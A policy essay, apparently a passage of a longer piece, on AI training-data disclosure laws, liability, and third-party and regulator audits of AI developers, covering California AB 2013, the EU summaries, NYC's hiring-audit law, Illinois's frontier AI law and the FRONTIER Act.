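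In California, private lawsuits do little to make up the difference. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the novelist would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to publish a summary, not just because it used her book. If she won, she could get an order against the developer or her money back, but not the civil penalties. Shen and colleagues conclude that AB 2013 has no clear path to enforcement. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law.

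### When disclosure changes nothing

Even an accurate summary may not affect what companies do. A customer who objects to the use of copyrighted books may have no alternative if every good writing model was trained on them. Companies can also respond to a disclosure law in ways that defeat its purpose, as food producers did with sesame.

When American law began to require sesame on allergen labels, some producers added sesame to foods that had not contained it. For a bakery that makes sesame buns, adding a little sesame to everything and listing it was cheaper than keeping stray seeds out of all its other bread, and producers faced little risk of a penalty for declaring too much. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer foods they could eat.

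AI developers can do something similar by stating that their data may include copyrighted and personal material, whatever it contains. Google's summary already comes close. Such a statement protects the company from accusations of hiding something, but gives readers no way to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

The impact gap is only partial, though. Shen and colleagues recommend aiming disclosures at journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else, and AIAL now does this for the EU. Its researchers are sharing their findings with the AI Office, which has used its new powers to question companies that published nothing.

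### Three kinds of liability

A developer can be liable for failing to publish a summary, for publishing a false one, or for what it did with the data. Critics who call for "liability" do not always mean the same kind, and the three kinds would have quite different effects.

Shen and colleagues focus on the duty to publish, and want lawmakers to give one agency clear responsibility and enough resources, and to set penalties in proportion to the violation. Blankvoort and colleagues urge the AI Office to act against large developers that openly ignore the rule. Without a substantial penalty, a developer may be better off saying nothing, because an honest summary could give copyright holders or privacy regulators evidence for a much larger claim. The US Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes, so a single book could cost a developer sixty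 times as much as a single violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

The strength of this incentive depends on copyright law. If American courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, which needs no permission, developers will have less to fear from admitting it, and the admission will be less useful to the novelist.

Heavier fines give developers more reason to publish summaries, and the EU's experience suggests that this works up to a point. Leading developers had published none in March 2026, when the AI Office could not yet fine them, and many had done so by August. The timing is consistent with fines having an effect, though other things also changed over those months, including the number of models on the market and the effort researchers put into finding summaries. But fines for publishing nothing don't make summaries useful. A developer that fears both the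 regulator and the copyright holders will prefer a vague summary to a detailed one or none at all, and the grades suggest that many made that choice. To change this, the AI Office would have to penalize inadequate summaries as well as missing ones.

Liability for false statements gives disclosure some force even where the disclosure law is weak. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, warn companies that investors and regulators can compare a training-data summary with everything else a company says. Their main example is the self-driving car company Cruise. In 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but reporting rules required it to tell regulators what had happened. When investors sued Cruise and its owner, General Motors,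 the judge compared the two accounts and allowed key claims to go ahead.

This is good evidence against the view that mandated documents have no consequences. But the ruling only let the case proceed, and the plaintiffs were investors who said the company had misled them, not the woman its car had injured. Such liability can also make documents vaguer. The judge let the investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not over the looser phrase "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to test against a definition. A developer following the same reasoning would write "publicly available data" instead of naming its sources.

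Lawsuits over the harm itself concern what the developer did, regardless of what it disclosed. They would satisfy critics such as Zalnieriute, who wants binding obligations and prohibitions, more than fines for poor documentation would. If using the novelist's book without permission were clearly illegal and expensive, developers would have a reason to license it or leave it out. They would also have a stronger reason to hide what they had used, so this kind of liability needs some way to establish what that was.

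Courts can make companies disclose information about their training data. In a case against OpenAI, a judge allowed copyright owners to inspect training data. In another, Meta told copyright plaintiffs that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a seventeen-year period. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found this "rather fanciful". But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the novelist would still need grounds to sue.

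Summaries also appear to be improving. In August AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, and its tracker now includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 has an F for usefulness, but those for its newer image models started at D+ and the latest has a C. The AI Office sent its first requests less than four months ago, so companies have had little time to respond to pressure from a regulator that can fine them.

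## Whether audits and regulator access would do better

Fines can push companies to publish better summaries, but someone still has to test a model to find out whether it works as its developer claims. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who helped invent model cards, has since done much of the research on who should do the testing and under what conditions.

Raji's early work concerned facial analysis software. The 2018 Gender Shades audit compared how well commercial products classified people of different skin types and genders, and Raji co-wrote a 2019 follow-up that tested the products again. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, credit Gender Shades with meaningful improvements to products already in use. Until then, NIST, the American standards institute, had regularly tested face recognition without measuring differences between demographic groups. As a result, according to Raji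 and colleagues, it overlooked for years that systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

The Gender Shades auditors had no contract with the companies and no legal powers. They needed neither, because anyone with a set of photographs could test the products. Auditors can't examine training data or a company's safety procedures that way, so they need the company's cooperation or the legal power to compel access. In 2020 Raji and others proposed a framework for audits inside companies, in which documents such as model cards give the auditor evidence but don't replace the audit.

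### What other industries have learned about audits

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compare thirteen audit schemes, including nursing home inspections, organic labelling and the auditing of company accounts. They look at five design features: the target and scope of the audit, the auditor's independence, the auditor's access, professional standards, and what happens after the audit. In nine of the thirteen schemes, the audited organization chooses and pays the auditor. All thirteen give the auditor some confidential information, which auditors of AI systems often can't get. Only four make the results public.

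The evidence is strongest on auditors' independence. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when the government paid them from a common pool rather than the firm they were auditing paying them directly. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors went easier on places they had inspected before. The trial is the most persuasive of these because randomization rules out the possibility that cleaner firms had hired stricter auditors. But it dealt with pollution, and people agree much more on how to measure pollution than on how to measure a model's safety.

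Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, also earned consulting fees from it, and many people think the firm's fear of losing the client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded by creating the PCAOB, a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues would like a similar board for AI, which could set rules on conflicts of interest and discipline auditors who broke them. They are less sure about making companies change auditors regularly, because an auditor who stays longer understands the company better.

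Critics consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened auditors at the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Even invited auditors may see only what managers select. An analysis of the accounting firm PwC's audits found that they had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Companies often cite trade secrets when refusing access, but NIST avoids this problem in face recognition by letting companies run their models through a special interface without handing them over.

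Auditors also need a precise question. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing "Is there bias?" with something like "Does this advertising platform break the disparate treatment rules of the Fair Housing Act?" An auditor can answer the second question, and a regulator can act on the answer. Raji and colleagues also propose a national incident reporting system to help decide which AI systems to audit. Complaints about nursing homes predict what inspectors later find. But people in low-income and minority neighborhoods are less likely to complain to their city about street conditions, so an agency that relied on complaints alone could neglect the people an AI system harms most.

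Professional standards matter because auditors can reach different conclusions about the same thing. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomized trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. But very detailed rules may lead auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgment.

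Publishing audit results makes it harder for a company to hide a bad audit, and repeated audits can catch broken promises. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, and later audits showed that it hadn't. Another option is to make publication conditional. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board keeps certain defects in an audit firm's work private if the firm fixes them within twelve months, which gives the firm a reason to act quickly.

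Even inspections with published results can work badly. Los Angeles's restaurant grades are the standard success story, but Raji and colleagues cite a study of grading in ten jurisdictions that found that grades were inflated and inconsistent, and that grading had drawn inspectors away from more serious hazards. Audits can also be expensive. One study put the average public company's cost of complying with the financial reporting rules passed after Enron at $2.2 million. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the five features may depend on one another. Good access, for instance, may achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

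### Audit washing and New York's hiring law

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, shows how an audit can go wrong when the audited company commissions it. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA and controlled the audit's scope. ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation of just one assessment and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue then publicized the results itself and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report.

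ORCAA may have done careful work within those limits. But a reader who saw only the announcement could easily have thought that someone had tested HireVue's products, when the auditor had mostly read the company's own documents. This is why Hartmann and colleagues warn of audit washing, and why a law that merely requires "an audit" may achieve little more than one that requires a document.

External audits also often have little effect. Birhane, Raji and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI auditing from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, law firms, consultancies, governments and civil society groups. They conclude that only some of this work leads to accountability. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, only 14% of abstracts contained the word "accountability". That figure doesn't measure results, and an academic paper's effects may take years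 to appear. Still, most of the papers ended with publication and didn't demand any changes.

The audits with clearer effects usually had someone pressing for a particular outcome. Foxglove, a British non-profit legal group, helped to overturn an algorithm that had set students' A-level grades and to stop the Home Office using another to sort visa applications. By contrast, Birhane and colleagues found little evidence of what commercial law firms' audits had achieved, partly because those firms sell confidentiality as part of the service. Confidential audits may lead to improvements, but outsiders have no way to check.

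New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. This is below the 0.8 minimum in the four-fifths rule, a common American benchmark for possible discrimination. But the law does not require employers to act on the result, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.75.

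Measured against the five features, Local Law 144 has a precise target, which many proposals lack. But its scope is very narrow, since selection rates don't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. Raji and colleagues also criticized the original proposal for requiring an "independent auditor" without clarifying how to select or vet one. The biggest weakness is that the law leaves the next step after an audit to the rejected applicant, who might have grounds to sue under discrimination law if she learns of the ratio.

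### Audits of the most capable models

American lawmakers have since turned to audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 and a similar law in New York cover disclosure and incident reports but don't require an audit. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely tracks the other two and adds a mandatory third-party audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other states' laws. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only audit requirement in any American AI law, but New York City also has one.

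The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, which can be a model card if it contains the required information. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and every three months they must send it a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

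From January 2028, a third party must check each year whether the developer has complied. Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work. This is partly true. The auditor checks that the developer has a framework covering the required topics and follows it, but the developer chooses its thresholds. A company that set lax thresholds and kept to them could pass.

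Illinois requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but critics could object that the AI auditing profession does not yet exist. In 2022 Raji and colleagues found no clear expectations of what a good AI audit involved or who was qualified to do one. Auditors have some time to agree on methods before 2028, and the law's demand for audits may help create the profession. If it doesn't, developers will have a great deal of say over what counts as best practice.

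The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's. It would go further by requiring developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. These verifiers would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, so meeting lax thresholds would no longer be enough. To allow for the lack of an AI auditing profession, this duty would start only a year after the department has licensed a verifier with room for clients.

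Fathom, which supports the bill, favors licensed verifiers that compete and can lose their licenses if their work proves unreliable. With competition, developers may prefer the most lenient verifier, a risk Raji and colleagues found among car inspectors. To counter this, the bill requires the department to revoke a license if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar power over auditors who certify a food supplier later linked to an outbreak. The incentive is sensible, but a verifier's leniency might come to light through a catastrophe. The bill also defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about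 whether a model meets that standard.

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), a column for accountants, objects that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Orr similarly complains that people who document a dataset afterwards tidy up the story. An auditor who arrives once a year depends heavily on what staff wrote down when they made their decisions.

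Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. OpenAI has endorsed the independent audits it would require, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), so at least one large developer finds them acceptable. Congress has been slow, however. By September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

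The White House has meanwhile relied on promises. On September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding". In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, though *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because each company will hire its own auditor, the auditors will be third-party and not external, despite the accord's wording.

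The table compares the three arrangements by the five design features.

| Feature | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports | Whether its safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate | Whether internal controls work |
| Independence | Developer hires the auditor; neither may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result | Developer hires a verifier that has shown the government it is independent of the industry | Company hires the auditor |
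| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | Unredacted records, staff and systems; the verifier must report any significant limits | No terms in the December commitments |
| Professional standards | "Generally accepted" standards and demonstrated competence | A license that the government can revoke | No terms in the December commitments |
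| Action afterwards | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Verifier reports to the government and the developer at least every six months and recommends fixes | Board committee reviews compliance |

None of the three stops the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor, which is the reform with the best evidence behind it. The frontier auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues also allows developers to pay, with safeguards. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result removes the most direct pressure, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

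The two legislative schemes also cover only part of what worries the critics. Both define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That definition does not cover a biased model rejecting a job applicant or a company copying a novelist's book.

### What a regulator can do that a hired auditor can't

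A regulator doesn't depend on the company for business, so it can decide whom to inspect and when. Raji and colleagues studied four schemes in which a regulator selects and pays the auditor, and in all four a public body does the auditing. Nursing home inspectors, for example, can visit the premises, read clinical records and interview people. Timing can matter too. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients rated them cleaner during inspection periods, which suggests that managers prepare for visits they know about.

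Regulators can also check the auditors. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies. So regulator access can improve audits by private firms, even if the regulator reviews only a few files itself.

How much a regulator sees depends on the wording of the law. The engrossed Illinois text gives the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General only redacted copies of the audit report, even on request. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets and security. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would send their reports to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them first.

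Access is most useful to a body that can act on what it finds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation of its transparency and compliance-audit rules and count each day as a separate violation, so a developer that delayed its compliance audit by 30 days could owe $30 million. According to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, the Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Auditors can't do that, regardless of who pays them. But the bill would also stop states from imposing new audit and transparency duties, so a weak federal regulator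 could leave the public with less protection than active states would have provided.

A lack of expertise is the main obstacle. The Food and Drug Administration has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when it assesses medical devices that use AI, and even NIST, which has real technical skill, long failed to compare demographic groups. A 2022 bill would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts because the agency lacked the staff for such work. Raji and colleagues think AI oversight needs far more people and skill than government agencies have, so they favor accredited private auditors under public supervision over a system run entirely by public inspectors.

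Regulator access also gives information to an agency without making it public. Illinois exempts incident reports, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from its freedom of information law, with good reason, since a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But if the agency misreads or ignores a report, outsiders will struggle to find out. Raji and colleagues suggest a public register with at least a summary of every audit, and they want journalists, law firms and public interest groups to be able to qualify for access alongside academics. An outside group could then compare what an auditor found with what the regulator did about it.
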